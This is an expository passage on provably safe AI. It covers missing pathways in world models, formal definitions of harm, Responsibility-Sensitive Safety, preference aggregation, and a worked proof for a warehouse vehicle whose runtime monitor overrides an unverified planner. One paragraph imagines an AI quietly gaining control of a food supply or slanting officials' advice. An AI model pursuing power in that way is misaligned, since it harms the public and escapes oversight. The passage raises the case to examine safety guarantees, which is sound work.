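Experience can reduce *p*. Suppose a missing pathway, if there is one, would cause harm on about one day in 100. After 300 days without harm, the chance that it exists falls from 1% to about 0.05%. Experience doesn't help in this way with pathways that only a rare event or a patient attacker would open. Running a thousand copies of the system doesn't average out the risk, because they all share the same omission.

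Dalrymple and colleagues give a related calculation for systems that act in steps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a safety proof stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, this lower bound is 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and about 2 × 10^−14 for a year. This decline is one reason to limit how long a system runs on a single proof, though a new proof helps only if someone has also checked that the model still fits.

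The 1% has to come from judgement, because nobody can count the pathways they haven't thought of. It may be too optimistic for a model of a new and complicated domain. Experts took twelve years to find the gap between the two proofs about WPA2, even though WPA2 was a well-documented standard.

### How much a conservative model leaves permitted

A more conservative model is less likely to omit a possibility, but it also leaves fewer actions that count as safe. When engineers add a possibility to the model, every action that counted as unsafe still does, and some that counted as safe may no longer. If they add enough possibilities, no useful action will count as safe, though how many that takes depends on the setting.

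**A fenced machine** leaves the most room for cautious assumptions. Suppose a robot arm stops within half a second when someone crosses a light beam, and the model assumes people may approach from any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The beam then has to be at least 1 metre beyond the arm's reach. If the engineers want to allow for someone running at 6 metres per second, they can move it out to 3 metres. The wider margin takes up floor space, but the arm can still do the same work. Stopping is nearly always safe, so the system can stop the arm whenever the situation is unclear.

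A power grid follows well-known physical laws, and its operators measure much of its state. They can't predict which line will fail next, so they commonly run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one component. For a grid with 10,000 components, that means checking 10,000 cases. Checking every pair of failures means about 50 million cases, and every set of three about 170 billion. Planning for more simultaneous failures also requires more spare capacity. If the model allowed any number of failures at once, no plan would pass, because no grid can deliver electricity with all its lines down. The operators can't play safe by switching everything off either, because hospitals and people on ventilators at home depend on the supply. They have to leave some combinations of failures out of the model, and a storm or a hacker may cause one of those.

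Researchers run a clinical trial because nobody knows what the drug does to people. If they had to prove safety under a model that included every reaction current knowledge can't rule out, they could never give the first dose. They can still guarantee limits on exposure, such as the number of people who receive the drug and the time between volunteers. In London in 2006, doctors gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in animals. They started each man's infusion only minutes after the previous one, and all six suffered organ failure within a day. A rule of one volunteer a day would not have protected the first man, but it would probably have spared the other five, even without a better theory of how the drug worked.

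If the model of **persuasion of the public** allows for anything that people sometimes do after reading something, then nearly any message might lead somebody to violence, and the AI has to stay silent. To permit more, engineers would need a theory of how people respond. Dickson points out that they wouldn't know whose minds to model, because a reader can repost a message anywhere, and that a true statement can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

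Engineers can prove properties of the communication channel instead. They could show that an account never sends more than a fixed number of messages, or that every post carries a signature identifying the person or AI that sent it. In a discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro suggests formalising prediction markets and voting systems to give people confidence that they work as designed. A proof about a voting system could show that it counted every vote correctly, and the proof would still hold if an AI had deceived every voter.

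## Whether harm and human values can be specified

To prove that an AI won't deceive voters, engineers would have to write down what counts as deceiving or harming someone. Even if a world model could predict exactly what each voter will read and do, someone would still have to decide which of those effects are unacceptable.

### Limits, rules and values

A safety specification can aim at a physical limit, a rule that some institution has agreed, or a value.

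| Target | Example | Who decides | What someone must observe | What people still disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A robot arm never presses on anyone with more than 100 newtons | Engineers, with medical advice | Force at the point of contact | Whether 100 is low enough |
| Institutional rule | Drivers give way to traffic already on a roundabout | A legislature or standards body | Positions, speeds and road markings | Whether the rule is a good one |
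| Value | Do no harm; respect autonomy | Nobody with authority over everyone affected | What people wanted, and how their lives would have gone otherwise | What the words mean, and how to apply them |

Even a limit on physical force involves a value judgement, since a force that bruises a young worker might break an elderly patient's rib. But once somebody has chosen the number, a sensor can measure the force and two engineers will agree about the reading. A traffic rule needs more interpretation, and a court can settle hard cases. Values are harder to specify. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion, a medical AI would need to know whether she understood the risk and whether her family pressured her in order to respect her autonomy. Two doctors who agree on all of that may still disagree about whether to override her refusal.

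### Harm compared with a default action

The definition of harm that philosophers use most is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

> *h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_*ā* = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

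Here *a* is the action someone took, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome, and *U* a number for how well off the affected person is. The formula compares *a* with a default action *ā* and sums over every outcome *y*\* that *ā* might have led to. The "max" counts only cases where the default would have been better, so a benefit to one patient doesn't cancel a harm to another.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, so a system that compares only survival rates can't distinguish them. Harm and benefit are measured against a default of no treatment, with survival counted as 1 and death as 0. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of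 patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. It also has a higher expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

Richens and colleagues make an AI system prefer treatment 1 by subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where *h* is harm and λ sets how much extra weight it gets. They tried this on a model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

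The formula is harder to use in a proof, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. If a trial shows that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive with a new drug, the drug's expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone who died on the drug would have died anyway, and 0.2 if they would all have lived. Engineers could prove the upper limit of 0.2 from the trial alone, but a specification that required expected harm below 0.2 would reject both treatment 1 and treatment 2. To do better, they need a causal model of the disease, which is part of the world model.

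Training a system on people's ratings of outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if developers retrain the system in the new environment.

### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a default utility *d*, which is how well off the person could expect to be. In their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

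- **H1.** The person ends up with a utility below *d*.
- **H2.** The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is "strict" if the action also meets a third:

- **H3.** The alternative would not really have led to something even worse.

To test whether an action "caused" an outcome, they change the action in their model and may keep other facts as they actually were. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so by a simple comparison it did him no harm. But if they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a version of their formula that counts only some of the causal paths.

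The default utility *d* separates harming people from failing to benefit them. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, *d* includes the tip, so a customer who leaves none has harmed the waiter. In much of Europe *d* doesn't include it, so the same act is harmless.

### A surgeon, a bystander and a car

Suppose a patient will die of appendicitis without an operation, and full health has a utility of 1, survival with a scar 0.9, and death 0. If the default is no operation, the formula gives a harm of 0 when the surgery succeeds. If the default is keyhole surgery, which would have left her at 0.95, the harm is 0.05. Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a different answer if *d* is 1. Holding fixed the fact that her appendix didn't burst, she would have had no scar without the incision, so the surgeon harmed her. The harm isn't strict, because without the operation she would in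 fact have died. A specification that forbade all harm in this sense would therefore ban the surgery, while one that forbade only strict harm would allow it.

The two-treatment example also covers failures to rescue. If a bystander walks past an untreated patient, the natural default is doing nothing, so the bystander causes no harm. If a doctor does nothing when their job is to give treatment 1, the default is treatment 1, and the expected harm is 0.3. The formula gives the correct result in both cases, but only after someone has specified who had a duty to act. In Beckers and colleagues' definition, that judgement goes into *d*.

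Richens and colleagues object that a default utility can't always correctly identify who did harm. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while an officer with a duty to help stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sniper kills the soldier. No rescue could have worked, yet the officer meets H1 and H2, because a rescue would have succeeded if the model holds fixed that the first sniper never fired. Lowering *d* to excuse the officer would also excuse the sniper who fired.

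In the last case, doing nothing is harmful. A self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. Beckers and colleagues give this outcome a utility of 0.5, against 0 for hitting the other car and 1 for no injury. Compared with doing nothing, the car caused no harm. Bob says that if it had alerted him, he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, and alerting him is the default, the harm is 0.5. Under the causal definition, the car harmed Bob either way, but the harm is strict only if the model includes alerting him as an option. A manufacturer could therefore get a proof of "no strict harm" by leaving that option out of the model, and a proof checker would not detect the omission.

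Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where two people disagree, which is useful in court. But it also means that the formula alone doesn't define harm in a specification. Somebody also has to supply the utilities, the causal model and the default, and a mistake in any of them can let a harmful system pass.

### ARIA's do-nothing baseline

One example of a specification in ARIA's 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This works well for a delivery robot because a robot that stays in its depot hurts nobody, which makes the limit demanding.

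ARIA also wants to apply verification to balancing power grids, where the same baseline would be far too weak. If a controller stopped balancing supply and demand, widespread blackouts would soon follow. A plan that needlessly cut off one hospital would look harmless by comparison, because the hospital would have lost power anyway.

Engineers could compare the system with current practice instead, as Richens and colleagues do for the negligent doctor. But current practice can be harmful too. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the prescription with itself and registers no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking about the drug should choose "no drug" as the default. That is reasonable for a question about one event,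 but engineers writing a specification have to fix the defaults in advance.

A limit on harm measured against doing nothing can also weaken over time. Once a hospital relies on an AI system and has let its old procedures lapse, switching the system off would do more damage than before, so the same limit would permit worse behaviour. It would help to set separate limits on harm relative to doing nothing, the old procedures and the best known alternative. These limits can't all be zero, though, because almost any decision leaves someone worse off than some alternative would have.

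### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Traffic law shows how people can turn a vague standard into mathematics. In many countries drivers owe others a duty of care, which roughly means driving as carefully as a reasonable person would. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical version called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Its rules are usually summarised like this:

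1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Formulas define these phrases. For rule 1, a safe gap depends on the two cars' speeds, the rear car's response time, and how hard each car can brake. *Vision Zero* (2019) states the intended result, that driving decisions would cause no more accidents if everyone complied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved part of this, that cars following the rules along a lane don't collide. The proof was done in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

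RSS had to specify several things that "reasonable care" leaves open, including how hard the car in front might brake. At 30 metres per second, a car needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but only 45 if it brakes at 10. Allowing for the harder braking adds 30 metres to the gap the following car must keep. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car guaranteed never to hit the one in front would have to assume the hardest braking of any vehicle in the world. RSS instead uses "reasonable and foreseeable" limits, which can differ between places. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a particular society accepts.

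RSS also defines who is responsible for a collision. If the car in front brakes harder than the agreed limit and the car behind hits it, the car behind has complied with RSS, even though people may be hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thus replaced "cause no harm" with something closer to "don't be at fault", which is much easier to prove.

Mobileye uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in its driving systems, and Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, published a free software library for it. The Chinese company Baidu and the French car-parts maker Valeo also announced that they would use it. In 2022 the standards body IEEE published standard 2846, which covers the assumptions that safety models for automated driving should make about other road users. Like RSS, it calls for stating those assumptions openly, but it is voluntary and doesn't require the RSS formulas.

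*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) criticises RSS for needing facts that a car may not have, such as the condition of the road and the state of the vehicle in front. A car that assumes the worst about all of them leaves such large gaps that it makes little progress in traffic. The paper also warns that changing conditions can make cars unsafe even when they all follow the rules. For example, the front car might leave an icy stretch and brake hard on dry road while the car behind is still on ice.

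RSS omits some of what people want from a considerate driver. A car can obey it and still make its passengers sick or never let anyone merge. The rules also apply only to road users that the car has detected. RSS is still a considerable success, because regulators and rival companies can argue about a braking limit in a way that they can't about "reasonable care". It builds on centuries of law and a shared idea of good driving, which most other uses of AI don't have.

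### Young's claim that specifications of harm are incomplete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data. His argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let *O* be whether something is really harmful, and *I* what the specification implies about it. *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about *O* before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem is:

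> *I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

Some uncertainty always remains. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *I*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well a system's specification matches what people mean.

The theorem assumes that *H*(*O*) is above zero and that harm is external, meaning that something outside the specification determines it. Young derives the result from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. But that inequality shows only that the left side is no greater than the right. For the left side to be strictly smaller, the specification must sometimes fail to distinguish a harmful situation from a harmless one.

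Ambiguity can cause that, but an external definition alone doesn't. For example, a city council decides what counts as speeding, and *H*(*O*) is above zero because some drivers speed and others don't. A specification that copies the council's limit removes all the uncertainty, provided the speedometer is accurate. The theorem therefore applies to harm only if the specification always misses something relevant. Young points out that medicine hasn't fully specified harm after thousands of years of trying. This historical evidence makes the assumption believable, but the mathematics adds little to it.

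Incompleteness also matters less for safety than it sounds, because a specification can be wrong in a harmless direction. Suppose that 2% of the actions open to a system are harmful, and compare two specifications:

| Specification | Harmful actions permitted | Harmless actions forbidden | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids nine-tenths of the harmful actions and nothing else | 1 in 10 | None | 85% |
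| Forbids a fifth of all actions, including every harmful one | None | 18 in 98 | 34% |

The overcautious specification scores much worse, yet it never permits harm. Young's ratio measures accuracy, so it counts a needless ban the same as a missed danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, because its safety depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

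Overcaution therefore gets around the theorem in practice, under two conditions. Engineers must have some reason to believe that the forbidden fifth contains every harmful action, which is the problem of missing pathways again. Some safe action must also remain permitted. A triage tool can't avoid harm by ranking nobody, so its engineers have to decide which harms to risk.

Young's alternative is itself a kind of overcaution. He suggests hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. This returns to physical limits instead of defining harm.

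*The Specification Trap* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to specifications that nobody can revise after deployment. People change their minds about harm, which is a good reason to plan for amendments. But each amendment needs a new proof, and anyone who can amend the specification can also remove its protections.

### When people disagree

Developers often avoid writing down values by training a model on people's preferences or on a list of principles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that the preference data or the principles then act as the specification, so the problem remains. Someone still has to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine the answers.

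ARIA lists elicitation, or finding out what people want, among its open problems, and notes that the relevant knowledge may be tacit, partial or spread among many people. Elicitation is harder when it involves probabilities. A nurse can say whether one patient should go before another, but few people have a considered view on whether a system's annual risk of killing someone should be one in a million or one in ten million.

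Combining the answers is a problem even when everyone answers clearly. Suppose the triage tool needs a rule for patients who are equally urgent, and three groups of the same size rank the options:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Longest wait | Most pain | Youngest |
| B | Most pain | Youngest | Longest wait |
| C | Youngest | Longest wait | Most pain |

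Suppose a hospital is choosing a rule for which patients to treat first. Two-thirds of people prefer "longest wait" to "most pain", two-thirds prefer "most pain" to "youngest", and two-thirds prefer "youngest" to "longest wait". Whichever rule the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings, including majority voting, can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid letting one person dictate the result.

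In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley draws on similar theorems from ethics and argues that a powerful AI shouldn't have a single utility function. One alternative is to leave some pairs of options unranked. A triage tool could then act on its own when all reasonable rankings agree and ask a nurse when they differ. Engineers could prove that the tool always asks in those cases, but someone would have to specify which rankings are reasonable.

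ARIA is interested in public deliberation and in bargaining formulas. John Nash's well-known formula picks the option with the largest product of everyone's gains. If option X would give two groups gains of 9 and 1, and option Y gains of 4 and 5, adding the gains favours X by 10 to 9, but multiplying them favours Y by 20 to 9. Multiplying also gives the same answer if one group measures its gains on a different scale, so nobody has to decide how one group's gains compare with another's. But gains have to be measured from a baseline, usually what each group would get without an agreement, and a group with a poor baseline has little to bargain with. The choice of baseline matters as much here as it does in the definitions of harm.

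Giving everyone a veto avoids these calculations, but it would permit few actions. If each of 100 people objected to a different random 5% of actions, only about 0.6% of actions would draw no objections. Real objections overlap much more, which is why societies can agree on laws, but an AI system used worldwide would still face many vetoes.

A mathematically fair method can also start from the wrong group of people. ARIA aims for specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". If a braking limit allows shorter gaps between cars, the passengers gain a quicker journey, but people in other cars bear part of the risk. If only the manufacturers chose the limit, a proof that the car respects it gives those people no reason to accept the limit. They would also need a way to challenge it later.

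*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a fully specified objective to a contract that covers every possible situation, which economists regard as an ideal that real contracts don't reach. When something happens that a contract doesn't cover, courts and social norms fill the gap. The paper proposes building AI that can use those norms as people do. This may well be the best way to handle values, but it gives up much of the assurance a proof offers, because the system's behaviour would depend on its own judgement about what the norms require.

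### Narrow prohibitions

Many engineers therefore prefer to prove that a system obeys a few narrow prohibitions, such as that a robot never presses too hard, that no payment leaves without two approvals, or that a DNA synthesiser never makes an unsigned sequence. People with very different values can accept these prohibitions, and engineers can use sensors or logs to check whether the system obeyed them. Prohibitions are also easier to combine than goals, because a system can obey ten of them without weighing one against another. Engineers should still check that some useful action satisfies all ten.

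Broader targets may be intractable as well as controversial. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises two papers. One proves lower limits on how hard alignment is, even under ideal conditions. The other treats corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down, as one of the few targets that remain tractable. Corrigibility is more ambitious than a limit on force, but it requires much less agreement than "respect human values".

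The main objection is that the gravest harms might not break any narrow rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a system can carry out its assigned task well and still have consequences its designers wanted to avoid. A company's AI could win every contract it bids for, lawfully and with two approvals on each payment, until its owner controls a country's food supply. Each step would be permitted, but together they would cause harm. A list of prohibitions covers the dangers somebody thought of, and a capable system may find others without looking for them.

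The best reply is to place prohibitions on things that many harmful plans need. Any plan to release an engineered virus needs someone to make the DNA, so if every synthesiser required a signature, the rule could block even plans that nobody has imagined. It would still rely on the regulator's judgement. Similar prohibitions could cover money transfers, access to weapons and large amounts of computing power. But an AI that gained influence by giving officials slightly slanted advice might not need any of these, and engineers would have to define "slanted" to forbid such advice.

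## A verified system in a limited domain, worked through

Engineers can prove that a machine controlled by an AI system obeys a very narrow prohibition, such as "never drive into a fixed obstacle". For example, a vehicle might carry pallets along a fenced warehouse aisle, with an unverified neural network, the planner, deciding when to speed up and slow down. A runtime monitor checks each action the planner proposes, and a verified braking controller takes over if the action could lead to a collision. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, and ARIA hopes to certify such combinations of main controller, monitor and backup as a whole.

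### What the engineers write down

| Part | For the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| Domain | One straight, level aisle, 60 metres long, with a fence, locked gates and obstacles that don't move |
| Actions | Any acceleration from full braking up to *a*. Guide rails keep the vehicle straight, and it never reverses |
| Sensors | A laser for the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle ahead, a speedometer for the speed *v*, and a clock |
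| Specification | *d* never falls below zero |
| Assumptions | The vehicle never accelerates faster than *a*, full braking slows it by at least *b*, and the monitor runs at least once every *t* seconds |
| Proof obligations | The vehicle starts safe, every action the monitor allows keeps it safe, braking keeps it safe, and the running code applies the monitor's rule as written |
| Trusted base | The proof checker, the equations of motion, the sensors and brakes, the software that operates them, the processor, and whatever stops the planner from changing the monitor |

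The planner may use cameras or any other input. The monitor uses only the three sensors in the table, so the proof doesn't have to cover the planner's image recognition.

### Deriving the monitor's rule

Before the monitor lets the vehicle accelerate, it has to make sure that braking at the next check will still be soon enough. In *t* seconds at acceleration *a*, the vehicle covers *vt* + *at*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. A vehicle that brakes at *b* from a speed *u* needs a distance of *u*²/(2*b*) to stop. The monitor therefore allows acceleration only if

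> *d* ≥ *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

Suppose *v* is 2 m/s, *a* is 1 m/s², *b* is 2 m/s² and *t* is 0.1 seconds. The vehicle would cover 0.205 metres before the next check and then need 1.1025 metres to brake from 2.1 m/s. If the obstacle is less than 1.3075 metres away, the monitor overrides the planner and brakes.

If the planner commands less than the maximum acceleration, the monitor can use the smaller value in the rule. For example, holding a steady 2 m/s requires only 1.2 metres.

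### Proving that the vehicle stays safe

The proof uses an invariant, as the one about bank transfers did. The invariant is that the vehicle always has room to stop:

> *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

This condition holds at the start, when the vehicle is stationary (*v* = 0). It also implies the specification, because *v*²/(2*b*) is never negative. The engineers still have to show that both kinds of step preserve it.

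**Accelerating.** After *s* seconds, where *s* is at most *t*, the remaining distance is *d* − *vs* − *as*²/2 and the speed is *v* + *as*. The invariant then requires

> *d* − *vs* − *as*²/2 ≥ (*v* + *as*)²/(2*b*)

As *s* grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so the inequality is hardest to satisfy at *s* = *t*. There it is the same as the rule the monitor has just checked.

**Braking.** After *s* seconds, the remaining distance is *d* − *vs* + *bs*²/2 and the speed is *v* − *bs*. The distance needed to stop is now

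> (*v* − *bs*)²/(2*b*) = *v*²/(2*b*) − *vs* + *bs*²/2

Both the remaining distance and the distance needed to stop have changed by −*vs* + *bs*²/2, so the invariant still holds. If the brakes decelerate the vehicle faster than *b*, it stops with distance left over.

By induction, the vehicle never drives into a fixed obstacle, however long it runs. The argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain or replace it without a new proof. By contrast, the engineers who checked ACAS Xu had to analyse its neural networks.

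The engineers should also check that the monitor isn't so strict that the vehicle can't move. The rule requires only 7.5 millimetres of free space to start from a standstill, so the vehicle can set off again unless something is closer than that.

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved the same rule for robots that drive along curves on an open floor. They require the distance to be strictly greater than the limit, which rules out even gently touching the obstacle. To keep the arithmetic simple, they measure the gap along two fixed directions and use the larger figure, so a robot may keep up to about 41% more distance than it needs. Their proof leaves *a*, *b* and *t* as symbols, so it also covers robots with different brakes.

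### A wet floor and a person

Suppose somebody spills water in the aisle, and full braking now slows the vehicle by only 1 m/s². The vehicle is moving at 2 m/s with an obstacle exactly 1.3075 metres ahead, so the monitor lets it accelerate. At the next check, it is moving at 2.1 m/s with 1.1025 metres left. The monitor brakes, but the square of the speed at the obstacle is

> 2.1² − 2 × 1 × 1.1025 = 2.205

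The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s, with half its kinetic energy left. The theorem is still true, but it assumes better brakes than this vehicle has.

The monitor could detect this by comparing successive speed readings. On the wet floor, each interval of braking reduces the speed by 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2. But if each reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the measured change can be off by 0.2, so the monitor can't confirm the problem until the third interval. By then the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can, so detecting the problem doesn't help. A brake test at the entrance to the aisle, where there is room to stop, would be more useful.

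A person walking in the aisle breaks a different assumption, that obstacles stay still. From 2 m/s, the vehicle takes up to 1.15 seconds to stop: 0.1 seconds until the next check and 1.05 seconds of braking. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.84 metres in that time, so the distance needed rises from 1.31 metres to about 3.15. Under the old rule, the vehicle could still be moving at more than 1.5 m/s when it hit them.

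Even 3.15 metres guarantees only that the vehicle has stopped before anyone touches it. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, and point out that a robot can satisfy it by stopping where a collision has become unavoidable. They therefore define passive friendly safety, in which the robot also leaves the other party enough room to stop. If a person takes a second to react and then slows down at 2 m/s², that adds 2.24 metres, for a total of about 5.4 metres. The proof then also has to assume how quickly people react and how quickly they can stop.

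### What caution costs

Sensor errors also add to the distance. Suppose the laser can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres and the speedometer by up to 0.1 m/s. When the speedometer shows 2 m/s, the true speed could be 2.1 m/s, so the monitor has to use that figure, which raises the distance from 1.3075 metres to 1.425. It then adds 5 centimetres for the laser, which brings the distance to 1.475 metres.

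If the laser can see only 4 metres ahead, these margins limit how fast the vehicle can go, because there might always be an obstacle just out of range.

| The monitor allows for | Distance needed to accelerate at 2 m/s | Top steady speed | Time for 60 metres at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, a dry floor and perfect sensors | 1.31 m | 3.8 m/s | 16 s |
| Sensor errors | 1.48 m | 3.7 m/s | 16 s |
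| Sensor errors and a wet floor | 2.69 m | 2.6 m/s | 23 s |
| Sensor errors and a person walking towards the vehicle | 3.40 m | 2.4 m/s | 25 s |
| All three | 6.37 m | 1.4 m/s | 42 s |

Allowing for everything makes the trip more than two and a half times as long. The engineers could recover most of the added time by using a laser with a range of 8 metres, which would cut the trip to 24 seconds. Or they could keep the original laser, rely on the fence and leave people out of the model, which would cut it to 23 seconds. The second option is probably cheaper, but the proof would then assume that nobody climbs over the fence.

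### KeYmaera X and ModelPlex

The warehouse proof is short enough to do by hand. For more complicated machines, engineers can use KeYmaera X, the theorem prover behind the proof about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or its predecessor KeYmaera. Both use differential dynamic logic, in which one formula describes a controller's decisions together with the physical motion that follows. The claim about the warehouse vehicle looks like this:

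```text
d ≥ v²/(2b) → [( (?rule; r := a  ∪  r := −b);
                 c := 0;
                 {d′ = −v, v′ = r, c′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ c ≤ t} )*] d ≥ 0
```

The first line lets the controller either accelerate, if the rule holds, or brake. The second line resets a clock. The third describes the motion, where *d*′ is the rate at which *d* changes, and ends the motion before the clock passes *t* or the speed falls below zero. The star repeats all this any number of times, and the square brackets mean that *d* ≥ 0 holds after every possible run. KeYmaera X can often prove such a claim without solving the equations of motion, though people usually have to supply the invariant.

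*Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists proofs in KeYmaera about the European Train Control System, aircraft manoeuvres, motorway traffic and robots. All of these proofs concern models. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that turns a proved model into checks for the real machine to run. It produces two monitors, together with proofs that they check the right conditions:

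- The controller monitor checks that each decision is one the model allows. For the warehouse vehicle, it would apply the stopping rule. If the check fails, the machine switches to a fallback that has its own proof, such as braking.
- The plant monitor checks that the machine and its surroundings are behaving as the model says they can ("plant" is the engineers' word for the physical part). Real motion never follows the equations exactly, so this monitor tests only the looser conditions that the safety proof needs.

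If the plant monitor's check fails, the machine can still brake, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking will be enough. Mitsch and Platzer explain that a guarantee for the fallback requires some limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the vehicle can brake correctly and still crash, as it does on the wet floor.

### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

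*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that ModelPlex's checks use real numbers, which a computer can't handle exactly. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem with a tool that automatically turns a verified model into machine code.

VeriPhy represents each number by two 32-bit integers, a lower limit and an upper limit, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. If the limits on *d* were 1.30 and 1.31 metres, whether *d* is at least 1.3075 would be unknown, and the warehouse vehicle would brake. If a limit gets too large for 32 bits, VeriPhy replaces it with infinity, so it can't wrap round as the bank balance did. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, then produces the machine code. The final theorem is that the machine stays safe as long as the sensors and motors work as specified and the program reports no violation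 of the physical model.

Bohrer and colleagues even removed most of KeYmaera X from the trusted base. Their tool exports each proof to a verified checker, which took 6.5 seconds to recheck the proof for their main example. People still have to trust several other things:

- the cores of two other proof assistants, about 12,000 lines in total, and definitions that people translated by hand from one to the other
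- the solver that settles questions of arithmetic
- a small program that reads in the proofs
- the barrier that keeps the unverified controller out of the monitor's memory
- the drivers, which are the programs that read the sensors and operate the motors

About 150 lines of specification describe what the drivers and other outside code should do, but engineers write that code themselves and don't prove it correct. In one test, the robot measured speed in millimetres per second and time in milliseconds, so distances had to be in micrometres. If a driver used another unit, the guarantee would no longer hold, as happened with the train's mismatched speed sensor.

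The theorem also allows the program to stop if it runs out of memory, so the warehouse vehicle would need brakes that come on automatically when the monitor stops sending signals.

### Tests on a robot and in a simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested VeriPhy on a small commercial robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it. They tested one controller that behaved correctly and another designed to speed up near the obstacle. The monitor overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away from it.

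The robot's model assumed that it could stop instantly, which was accurate enough at that speed, so its rule only required *d* to be at least the top speed multiplied by *t*. At 2 m/s, that rule would let the warehouse vehicle get within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, although it needs a metre to brake. VeriPhy would compile either rule correctly, so the engineers have to know which model suits their vehicle.

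The laser's readings were correct to within 3 centimetres, but it detected only about 94% of obstacles. The theorem assumes correct readings, so it doesn't cover the roughly 6% that the laser missed.

A year later, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car that accelerates and steers. The paper proved that the car obeys the speed limit at each waypoint on its route, and that it can always reach the next waypoint while that waypoint is still ahead. People had to intervene 279 times in the first proof and 589 times in the second, while KeYmaera X carried out about 280,000 steps automatically. The theorems don't mention obstacles, so avoiding collisions depends on whoever chooses the waypoints and speed limits.

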